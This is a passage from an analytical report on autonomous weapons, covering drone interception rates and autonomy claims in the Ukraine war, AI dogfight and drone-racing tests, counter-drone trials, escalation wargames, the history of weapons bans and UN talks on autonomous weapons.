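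That rate comes from the Air Force's nightly reports. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, added up the reports for December 2025 and found that Russia launched 5,131 drones, 38 per cent of them decoys, and Ukraine stopped 81 per cent of the total. Counting decoys inflates the rate. If all 987 drones that got through were armed, the defences stopped only about 69 per cent of the armed ones.

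The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* measures hits instead. In December about 17 per cent of all the drones launched hit something, or 28 per cent if decoys are left out. These percentages fit the German totals almost exactly, probably because both organisations used the same Air Force reports, so they don't confirm each other independently. In the institute's figures for the whole year, hits rose from 2 to 3 per cent of launches in January and February 2025 to between 11.5 and 18.7 per cent from April onwards, while Ukraine was still building up its interceptor force.

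In some large raids deep into Ukraine, about 5 per cent of the drones hit, while on days with 100 to 200 drones the share could reach 40 per cent or more. Russia may send smaller groups against thinly defended places near the front, in which case the choice of targets explains the difference, not the size of the raid. The figures therefore may not be evidence against the idea that big attacks overwhelm defences.

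Fedorov claimed that interception approached 90 per cent over the winter of 2025–26, according to razomua.media's *27,000 drones in winter — and 90% shot down*. The German count gives 84 per cent for November and 81 per cent for December. If the winter average was near 90 per cent, either the rate rose sharply in the later months or Fedorov was counting something else.

### How much autonomy is in use

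Machine guidance towards a target that a person has chosen is now common. Bondar found that all mass-produced versions of the Molniya drone have this feature by default. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025. Not all of them necessarily used machine guidance, because a pilot whose link still works may steer the drone all the way to the target.

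Makers often claim more than the evidence supports. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted drone swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no evidence that it had fielded one. ZALA, which makes the Lancet, credited the weapon with hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and some took the strike as a sign of autonomous guidance. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought a person had been steering the Lancet.

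Independent researchers were long sceptical about full autonomy. In March 2025 Bondar told Nover that "killer robots" were not yet on the Ukrainian battlefield (*In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). In June the Institute for the Study of War published Stepanenko's (2025) report, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Fried called claims of full autonomy for the Lancet and the Ukrainian Saker Scout exaggerated.

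By April 2026, Bondar had changed her assessment and thought Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Examples that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained a mobile-network modem, while those from October and November had no communication equipment. They carried a camera, a small Nvidia computer and software trained to recognise objects. An operator couldn't have steered these later drones, so software must have guided them to the end of their flight.

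The evidence that the V2U chooses its own targets is its recognition software and its behaviour. The missing modem does not show this, because a drone without a link can also attack a fixed point. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But this was before the first V2Us without a modem turned up, so a person may have been able to intervene. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though she calls this an inference.

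In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had already attacked on their own in 2024, in what he called "Terminator" mode. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying that "we know everything will be dead" after such a launch. According to AI Directory's *Ukrainian drone maker claims autonomous drones killed soldiers*, piloted drones later checked the area and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and the team concluded that its drones had killed them. But shells, mines and other drones were also killing people near Bakhmut, so the soldiers may have died from another cause. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the test as a one-off and qualifies the claim with "if true". A Ukrainian commander told New Scientist that his unit uses only semi-autonomous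 tools.

The best-documented case of a drone apparently choosing its own target is the strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians near a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials and specialists examined the wreckage and concluded that the drone, a Molniya, had chosen its final target. Operators had sent it towards a particular petrol station, and the specialists think it then searched for an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building.

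Several findings support their conclusion. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and about six of them flew together without transmitting. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that the missing antennas alone would prove little, since such a drone could be following a programmed route. The stronger evidence came from the unencrypted computer, which held terrain images for navigation and, the specialists said, code showing what kinds of target the drone was trained to attack.

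The evidence still comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw two other drones that had failed to explode, but the Times did not show wreckage from the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed only that the computer in a photograph was its product. Bondar said the attack would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians if the findings were confirmed. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so whether this case is the first depends on the standard of proof.

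Three days before the strike, Ukrainian media were already reporting such drones over the city. Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence-technology adviser to the president known as Flash, said Russia was using an autonomous Molniya there on a mass scale, according to the Ukrainian news site DSnews. Ukrainian officials later dated the tests to May. They have not published a total for the autonomous version, and other outlets describe the attacks as experimental, so the number is probably small compared with the thousands of Molniyas that Russia launches.

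According to Fedorov, Ukraine is also testing software that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. In September 2025, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* repeated a Wall Street Journal account of three Ukrainian drones whose software jointly determined when to strike a Russian position.

| Reported case | What people chose | What software reportedly chose | Outside check |
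|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, 2024 | The area | Any target found there | None; the team inferred the deaths afterwards |
| Seven V2Us, May 2025 | A planned mission | A group of vehicles and civilians | None; a link to an operator was possible |
| Three Ukrainian drones, 2025 | The Russian position | The moment to strike | A newspaper's account |
| Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | The petrol station | An object at or near it | Reporters saw similar drones |
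| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Not public | The target | None; no reported deaths |

Nobody outside the two armies and their suppliers has confirmed an attack in which software alone chose the target, although the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia strike make it likely that some have happened. In each case with enough detail to judge, a person chose at least the area or the mission. Whether that counts as a human choice of target depends on the definitions. The Pentagon could class the Zaporizhzhia drone as semi-autonomous if a petrol station counts as a specific target that an operator selected. Under the UN chair's understanding, the drone is autonomous because the system determined which object to hit.

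### What a war without air superiority leaves open

Neither side has been able to destroy the other's air defences. Russian jets drop glide bombs from dozens of kilometres behind the front, and in October 2025 Ukraine had fewer than 30 relatively modern Western aircraft. Both armies also used up much of their artillery ammunition in the first two years. Drones took over work that aircraft and guns would otherwise have done, so the 70 per cent of losses they cause measures how useful they are to armies that lack alternatives.

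Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, argues that NATO should not try to match Russia's output of small drones. He thinks American aircraft could suppress Russian air defences and then bomb the front and the rear cheaply. If he is right, drone crews working 10 to 20 kilometres from their targets, and the factories that supply them, might not survive long. But American pilots have never faced defences as dense as Russia's, and Meduza doubts that European air forces could suppress them without American help.

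The effect of drones on the stalemate is also hard to separate from other causes. The front had largely stopped moving by late 2022, when both armies still had few drones. Ukraine has at times had more and better drones than Russia without winning the war. The war also doesn't show who could keep making drones if the Chinese parts both armies depend on were cut off.

The fight for Mosul suggests that air superiority would not remove small drones entirely. In 2017 American and allied aircraft controlled the sky over the city and struck up to 500 targets a week, but Islamic State still bombed troops with shop-bought quadcopters that flew below those aircraft. General Raymond Thomas, an American commander, said the enemy had "tactical superiority" in that lower airspace for a time. But Islamic State had at most about a dozen drones in the air at once. Fried estimates that the armies in Ukraine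 use 10,000 a day, and no air force has yet tried to suppress drones on that scale.

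## Tests and exercises with autonomous weapons and defences against them

Controlled tests avoid the unreliable counts from the war in Ukraine, but in many of the best-known tests the machine had information that an enemy would not provide.

### Simulated and real dogfights

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between programs flying simulated F-16 fighters. Eight teams competed over three days for the chance to fight a human, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final. Falco, a program from the small Maryland company Heron Systems, won the contest and on 20 August beat an Air Force instructor pilot, call sign Banger, in all five of their fights. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credits Falco's victory over the pilot to aggressive and precise manoeuvres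 that he could not match.

Heron trained Falco with reinforcement learning, in which software repeats a task and is rewarded for better results. Over about five weeks, Falco fought billions of simulated dogfights against 102 other programs. Aviation Week's *DARPA* lists the conditions that helped it. Falco always had the exact position and movement of both aircraft. The fights were one against one, and an aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long, so nobody had to decide when to fire. Banger sat in a chair wearing a virtual-reality headset, which spared the pilot the forces of a real turn but also took away the view from a real cockpit.

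The simulation did not enforce the safety rule that forbids pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other in real training flights. Banger said habits learned under such rules made him reluctant to take near head-on shots, and that Falco exploited this. That may be a real advantage for uncrewed aircraft, since they risk no pilot in a collision. Banger had the advantage of being able to change tactics between fights, while Falco could not learn from them. In the last fight he flew down to the minimum altitude, where earlier versions of Heron's software had often hit the simulated ground, and still lost.

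Precision seems to have mattered more than speed in Falco's win, at least against the other programs. Falco adjusted its controls only about ten times a second. Heron's lead developer thought many of the rival programs did so about fifty times a second, and he credited Falco's aim to smoother control. The win is often attributed to reaction time. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in December 2023 that a pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act and software a microsecond, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024).

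DARPA and the Air Force first let AI software fly a real fighter in December 2022, using the X-62A, a converted F-16 with pilots aboard who could take over. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. By September 2023 the team had made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, and the pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over.

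Officials refused to say who won, citing national security. The War Zone reports that the software tracked its opponent using pods, fitted to both aircraft, that exchanged their positions and movements by radio. The data were noisier than in the simulation, but an enemy would not send any. The X-62A had no sensors that could see in every direction, and an ordinary camera gives the direction of another aircraft but not its distance. The flights are therefore good evidence that software can manoeuvre safely close to another jet, but almost no evidence that it can beat one that is hiding its position.

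In April 2026 the Air Force removed part of this help. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the X-62 intercepted a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights, guided by its own infrared sensor pod. The figures come from the Air Force, which ran the tests with the pod's maker, Lockheed Martin. Intercepting a trainer is also much easier than fighting an aircraft that turns to attack.

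The software has since moved to more ordinary aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI program was flying a modified F-16 from the regular fleet, again with a pilot aboard, but its programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how such software would perform in real combat. In Sweden, Saab says its own program has flown a Gripen E fighter through combat scenarios against opponents too distant to see (Airforce Technology, *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*). Such fights depend on radar and missiles, so losing sight of a nearby opponent matters less.

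### Races between drones and human pilots

Drone races test a machine's onboard sensors more severely, because the organisers can ban outside help. In 2022 an autonomous racing drone called Swift beat champion pilots for the first time on an indoor track. It carried a depth-sensing camera, and its developers had trained part of its vision system using precise position measurements from cameras around the hall.

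The organisers of a 2025 autonomous drone race in Abu Dhabi allowed no such measurements at any stage, and gave every drone the same hardware with a single ordinary camera. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which their team at Delft University of Technology built. The course was two laps through 11 square gates in a hall 100 metres long. The Delft drone reached about 100 kilometres an hour and finished its fastest run in 16.56 seconds.

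The drone then beat three former world champions in knockout races. The published results give no time for the human in any of these races, and none for the drone in the final, so the times do not show how the final was decided. The drone's recorded semi-final time was still clearly faster, at 16.59 seconds, while the human pilots who finished in the semi-finals and the third-place race took between 19.14 and 20.74 seconds.

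The program that won the time trial for autonomous drones completed five of its seven flights and crashed twice because hard turns exceeded the range of its accelerometer. After the team corrected for this, the program completed all three of its flights, too few to establish a crash rate. A slower version completed 38 of 43. In simulation all the versions succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, but the simulator did not reproduce the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes.

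The Delft drone had a map of the gates, which never moved, and its vision system relied on their rectangular shape. The team could also fly the course beforehand to adjust the camera settings. A drone attacking a vehicle would have none of these advantages. The Delft drone also could not see other drones, and in a race with four drones on the track it flew into one it was lapping. An interceptor drone's main job is to find and reach another drone in the air.

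Some of these gaps are closing. At the next Abu Dhabi event, in January 2026, the Delft team won the main multi-drone race, in which the drones had to avoid one another (DRONELIFE, 2026). In the contest between humans and machines, the pilot Minchan Kim won a best-of-nine match in the last race, after the autonomous drone hit a gate. This account comes from *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026), written for the institute whose drone lost, so it is unlikely to understate the drone's performance. *On Your Own* (2026), a paper in a robotics journal, also reports matching professional pilots in a hall with no external tracking. Autonomous drones can thus race at about the level of the best humans, but the result still depends on who crashes.

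Taking away the map appears to make the task much harder. At the semi-final of a 2026 contest organised by Anduril, the teams did not know in advance where the gates would be. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that one team flew slowly and another crashed at the first gate. Two teams are weak evidence, but they suggest that speed on a known course is a poor guide to speed on an unknown one.

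### Many drones and one supervisor

The largest drone formations are the least autonomous. Light shows have flown more than 10,000 drones at once, but each follows a path planned in advance. In October 2016, three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The Pentagon said the drones made decisions together and closed up the formation when some dropped out. The drones did not attack anything, and nobody tried to jam them. In a peer-reviewed experiment published in 2022, ten palm-sized drones from Zhejiang University flew together through a bamboo forest using only onboard cameras and computers.

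DARPA's OFFSET programme tested how many machines one person can supervise. In its final exercise, at Fort Campbell in 2021, one commander directed more than 100 drones and ground robots through a mock town. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and her colleagues used body sensors to estimate the commanders' workload. The workload often rose above the level they defined as overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders still finished their missions.

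One person could do this because the commander gave tasks to groups of machines. If a supervisor needs ten seconds to check and approve each attack, 100 attacks take nearly 17 minutes, far longer than most drones would have over a defended target. An army that wants one person to run a large attack therefore has to let that person approve targets in batches or let the software choose. Kendall went further, concluding that "if a human being is in the loop, you will lose."

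Exercises with larger machines are at an earlier stage. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave broad instructions to an uncrewed YFQ-44A jet, which worked out the manoeuvres itself. On 26 October two jets of the same family flew coordinated combat manoeuvres under AI control for the first time, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026). The Air Force hopes to have 500 such aircraft ready for combat by 2032. In December, *US Air Force's 650 MPH Autonomous Fighter Jet Fires Live Missiles* (Greenbaum, 2026) reported that a competing design, the YFQ-42, had fired live missiles for the first time. A firing test shows that the aircraft can launch a missile safely, but not whether its software can choose a target.

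Failures at sea have been more public. In a US Navy exercise off California in May 2025, more than a dozen of about 30 small drone boats stopped obeying commands and went into a safety mode that left them drifting, according to The Wall Street Journal. The safety mode prevented worse behaviour, but in battle the drifting boats would have been easy targets.

### Trials of defences

Governments and manufacturers have published several successful trials, usually without saying how many attempts failed.

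| Defence | Trial | Reported result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DragonFire laser | Hebrides, 2025 | Shot down drones flying at up to 650 km/h | British defence ministry |
| Radio-wave weapon | Wales, by April 2025 | Stopped more than 100 drones across all trials, including two swarms in one engagement | British defence ministry |
| Leonidas microwave weapon | Indiana, August 2025 | Disabled 61 drones out of 61, 49 of them with one pulse | Epirus, the maker |
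| Vehicle-mounted 30 mm gun and missiles | Arizona, December 2023 | Hit several drones | US Marine Corps |

A laser has to stay on one drone until it burns through a vital part. If that takes five seconds, plus one to move to the next target, the laser can stop 12 drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour in the 72 seconds they take to cross the last three kilometres. Jet drones flying at 350 kilometres an hour cross that distance in 31 seconds, so the laser can stop only five. Cloud, rain and smoke shorten the laser's range. The British Ministry of Defence puts the cost of a DragonFire shot at about £10, far less than the cost of a drone, but the number of drones that arrive together matters more.

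High-power microwaves and radio waves damage or disrupt electronics across a wide beam, so they can stop many drones at once. They should also work against drones guided by cable or onboard software, which jamming cannot stop. However, the British weapon has a range of only about a kilometre, which a jet drone covers in ten seconds.

The most useful official result comes from June 2024, when the Pentagon's counter-drone office tested several companies' systems in Arizona against mixed attacks of up to about 50 drones arriving within minutes. The office concluded that no single system could stop such an attack and that defenders would need several kinds working together. This weakly supports Garfinkel and Dafoe's suspicion that large attacks expose gaps that small ones do not.

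Army staff have also found problems in the field that range tests do not show. The US Army sent laser weapons mounted on armoured vehicles to the Middle East in 2024, and its acquisition chief, Doug Bush, told senators that heat, the amount of electronics and the wear of constant movement made them much harder to use than lasers at a fixed site. Published trial data on interceptor drones are scarcer. The Wall Street Journal reported that one of Anduril's interceptors crashed during a 2025 test in Oregon and started a fire that burned 22 acres, but a failure rate cannot be calculated without the number of flights.

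### How far image recognition degrades

Peer-reviewed research on image recognition mostly uses photographs of streets and everyday objects, because armies keep their images secret. In 2019, Claudio Michaelis and colleagues tested standard object-detection programs and found that fog, snow, blur and similar distortions cut their performance to between 30 and 60 per cent of its normal level. The same year, Michael Alcorn and colleagues turned familiar objects to unusual angles and found that a recognition program misidentified them in 97 per cent of possible positions. Newer programs do better on such tests, but drones often film vehicles at angles, at distances and in weather that few of their training pictures include.

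In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that had learned to recognise missiles from one angle. When it was shown missiles from another angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported 90 per cent confidence. In a weapon, the false confidence is worse than the low accuracy, because software that reports low confidence can pass the decision to a person or break off the attack.

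People who try to fool detection software can degrade its performance more than bad weather does. Scharre describes a DARPA trial in which eight US Marines tried to approach a detection system that engineers had spent days training on them. All eight reached it undetected by moving or disguising themselves in ways the training data didn't include. The trial was small, and engineers could have retrained the software afterwards. Allied crews and German engineers kept adjusting to each other in the same way over the homing torpedo. The trial still shows that a test in which nobody tries to deceive the system will overstate its performance.

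### Wargames about escalation

Researchers use wargames, in which people play the decision-makers, to study how governments might react to autonomous weapons, because test ranges cannot show this. In a wargame that the American research organisation RAND reported in 2020, players acted for the United States, China, Japan and North and South Korea in a future crisis. The speed of the autonomous weapons led to unintended escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much freedom their weapons had. RAND suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, because attacking crewed forces puts lives at risk.

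A single game with a few players can reveal how a crisis might escalate, but not how likely that is. RAND also did not run a matching game without autonomous weapons, so the game cannot establish that they caused the escalation.

In wargames with national-security professionals, published in 2022, Lin-Greenberg compared groups that lost a remotely piloted drone to enemy fire with groups that lost a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone retaliated less. This finding and RAND's can both be true, because losing a machine may provoke less anger, while machines that respond instantly leave people less time to calm down.

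In a larger exercise, Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues gave 214 national-security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between the United States and China that involved AI-enabled weapons. Language models then played the same game. Many of their choices broadly matched the experts', but some individual actions differed significantly, so language models are not yet a substitute for human players.

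### From the test range to combat

Trials can rank weapons differently from combat. In the Pentagon's second Drone Dominance contest, in 2026, none of the four entrants tied directly to Ukrainian drone makers placed in the top five, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*. One of them, Grim Tech, claims to deliver up to 350,000 drones a month to the war. The contest may have measured qualities that matter less at the front, or these companies may succeed in Ukraine because they produce cheaply and in bulk. The contest compared attack drones in general rather than testing autonomy, and its results do not measure how much performance differs between tests and combat.

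A clearer case is the Patriot missile system in the 1991 Gulf War, which had an automatic mode and very little time to engage each target. It had reportedly intercepted its target in all 17 of its pre-war tests. The US Army at first claimed high success rates against Iraqi missiles too, but in 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 per cent of engagements. The true figure could be higher, because Patriot may have destroyed some warheads without leaving strong evidence. Interception was difficult partly because Iraq had lengthened its missiles to increase their range, and many broke up as they fell. The pieces tumbled unpredictably and acted as unintended decoys.

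## The record of attempts to ban or limit new weapons

Militaries countered gas, tanks and homing torpedoes unilaterally, but governments have also tried to stop new weapons by agreement. Attack from the air was one of the first things they tried to ban.

### Aircraft, 1899 to 1935

At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates first voted for a permanent ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. William Crozier, an American army captain, then persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that balloons could not yet be steered, so their bombs would hit bystanders by chance, but that later aircraft might strike accurately at a decisive moment and shorten a battle.

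The declaration also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", which included aeroplanes, four years before the first one flew. It bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying once a state outside the agreement joined the war. Britain was the only major power to refuse it.

The ban had lapsed by the time the conference met again in 1907, when steerable airships were flying in France and Germany. Delegates renewed it until the close of a third peace conference. The United States signed, and this time so did Britain, probably because aircraft could fly over the navy that protected it. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not sign, so Italy did not violate the ban when it bombed Libya in 1911, and the ban did not apply to the First World War. The third conference never met, so the 1907 ban has technically never expired.

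The 1907 conference also extended the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns to attacks "by whatever means", to include aircraft. This rule had wider support because it limited the choice of target and left armies free to buy the weapon. But it did not make clear whether a town with a railway junction or one anti-aircraft gun counted as undefended, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

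Jurists from six countries met at The Hague in the winter of 1922–23 to try again to limit bombing from the air. Their draft rules allowed bombing only of military objectives and forbade bombing to terrorise civilians. No state adopted them. A disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 discussed abolishing bombers, but airliners could be converted into bombers, and Britain wanted to keep using bombers to police remote territories. Germany left the conference in October 1933.

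The victors of the First World War imposed the Treaty of Versailles on a defeated Germany and forbade it to have an air force. Germany secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from 1925 and announced its new air force in 1935. The ban probably delayed German development by years, but it lasted only until the victors stopped enforcing it.

### Poison gas

The 1899 conference also banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany had accepted the ban, and in 1915 it defended its chlorine attack at Ypres by pointing out that the gas came from cylinders, not shells.

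The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war by any method, along with biological weapons. It left states free to make and store gas, and many joined only on condition that they could retaliate in kind, so in practice they promised only not to use gas first against one another. The main European powers had joined by 1930. The United States signed but did not ratify until 1975, and Japan did not join until 1970.

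Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, although both countries were parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. Japan used gas in China, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s, although Iraq and Iran were also bound by the protocol. The European armies of the Second World War kept large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other on the battlefield. In each case of use, the victims had little protection and could not retaliate on the same scale. Fear of retaliation and the low value of gas against troops with good masks fit this pattern better than respect for the treaty does.

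Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why the United States refrained from using gas in the Second World War. American planners studied using it against Japanese-held islands, where Japan could have done little in return, but the United States kept President Roosevelt's promise not to use it first. Some scholars take this as evidence that a moral taboo had taken hold.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went much further by banning production and storage and giving inspectors access to factories. It has 193 parties, and the last declared stocks were destroyed in July 2023. International investigators nonetheless found that Syrian forces had used sarin and chlorine after Syria joined in 2013.

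### Submarines

Britain, which submarines had brought close to defeat in 1917, proposed abolishing them at naval conferences in 1921–22 and 1930. France and other states with weaker surface fleets refused. The 1930 conference instead agreed that a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or persistently refused to stop. A 1936 protocol restated this rule. Germany accepted it that year, and nearly 50 states had done so by 1939.

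A German submarine torpedoed the British liner *Athenia* without warning on 3 September 1939, a few hours after Britain declared war. The captain had broken his orders, but Germany lifted its restrictions step by step over the following year. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. After the war, the Nuremberg tribunal found that Admiral Dönitz had violated the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on this, partly because the British and American navies had also sunk ships without warning.

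Submarine crews could hardly obey the rule to search and evacuate merchant ships before sinking them and still fight. A submarine depends on staying hidden, and surfacing to search a merchant ship exposed it to the ship's gun and gave the ship's crew time to radio for help. It also had no room for survivors. Escorted convoys, the most successful countermeasure to the submarine, made the rule unworkable because stopping a ship in a convoy to evacuate it was close to suicidal.

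### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the UN now discusses autonomous weapons, agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol forbids using these lasers or transferring them to anyone. It does not cover accidental blinding by other lasers, such as rangefinders and devices aimed at an enemy's optical equipment, and it does not provide for inspections. More than 100 states have joined, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States.

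Nobody has confirmed the battlefield use of a laser built to blind since such weapons were banned. Armies had shown some interest in them. A Chinese company was offering a portable model for sale in 1995, and the United States cancelled a rifle-mounted device that autumn. But smoke, rain and protective goggles weaken a laser, and a soldier who can aim one at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy. The ban's narrow definition also let armies keep every laser they valued. The ban may have stopped a cheap and cruel weapon from spreading, or it may have forbidden something that few armies would have bought in quantity.

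### Agreements that held for longer

Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of weapon, destroying all 2,692 of their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side watched the other destroy its missiles and monitored a missile factory. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 halted a race in battleship numbers for more than a decade. Battleships and missile launchers are large, expensive and hard to hide, and few states had them.

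Fear of retaliation and ease of verification work together, as an invented example shows. Arland and Borland are at war, and both have a banned weapon but are not using it. If Arland starts using it, Arland gains 3 units of advantage a month until Borland notices and retaliates. After that, both lose 1 unit a month compared with mutual restraint. The war has a 90 per cent chance of lasting from each month to the next, so later months count for less.

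| Months before Borland retaliates | Arland's expected gain | Arland's expected later loss | Does breaking the ban pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 9.0 | No |
| 2 | 5.7 | 8.1 | No |
| 3 | 8.1 | 7.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 10.3 | 6.6 | Yes |

Good masks reduce the gains in the first column, which is one way a countermeasure can help a ban hold. If Borland has no such weapon and cannot retaliate, Arland avoids the loss and has no material reason to hold back. Italy was in roughly this position in Ethiopia. The example leaves out moral objections and pressure from other states, so it may underestimate how often restraint lasts.

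### Talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, and a group of governmental experts took over in 2017. The group's drafts have included a disputed definition of these weapons, restated that the laws of war apply to them, and called for human judgement and control suited to the circumstances. The drafts have also listed ways to keep that control, such as limiting a weapon's types of target, operating time and area. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

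Governments that wanted faster progress also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, though it is not binding. A resolution goes to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee: for, against, abstaining | General Assembly: for, against, abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
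| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The yearly changes in support mean little, because the totals also depend on which states are present to vote. In 2023, 12 fewer states voted for the resolution in the Assembly than in committee a few weeks earlier. In 2024, the Assembly total was higher than the committee total, which *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributed to five additional states, including Botswana and Grenada.

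Several military powers have opposed or abstained on UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists India and Russia among the opponents that year and China and Israel among those abstaining. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to all states, including those outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The 2025 resolution refers to "an emerging arms race", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

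Russia and the United States maintain that the existing laws of war are enough. China has said it favours banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but its proposed definition requires, among other things, that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little. After the experts adopted their text in September 2026, Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted the advocacy group Lex International as naming the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the key opponents of treaty negotiations.

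The convention's review conference in Geneva that November was the best opportunity to begin such negotiations. According to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and about 100 countries supported binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

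Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and the conference never formally adopted an agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that after talks through the last night, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. The agreed text did not include the word "negotiate", and states dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence.

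Anews reports that the expert group may still recommend a binding protocol, so the outcome does more than extend the talks. But the consensus rule still applies, and the states that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a treaty in 2028. Farge's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* quotes a diplomat as saying that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "at least" remained possible.

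Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross want to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. If talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons stay blocked, the alternative is for willing states to write their own treaty. Norway began such a process in Oslo in 2007, and it led to a 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. A similar process produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.

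### American policy and a supplier's refusal

National rules can change faster than treaties, becoming either looser or stricter. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, including the vague requirement for human judgement, without a vote in Congress. A supplier can set a stricter limit in its contract, as an American AI company tried to do in 2026.

Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 for its Claude AI models. It refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that attack without human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use, and in late February he gave Anthropic a deadline to agree.

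Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined. He said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not reject them on principle, but argued that current AI models were too unreliable to run them. The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in weapons without human involvement, and that a private company should not decide which lawful military uses to allow.

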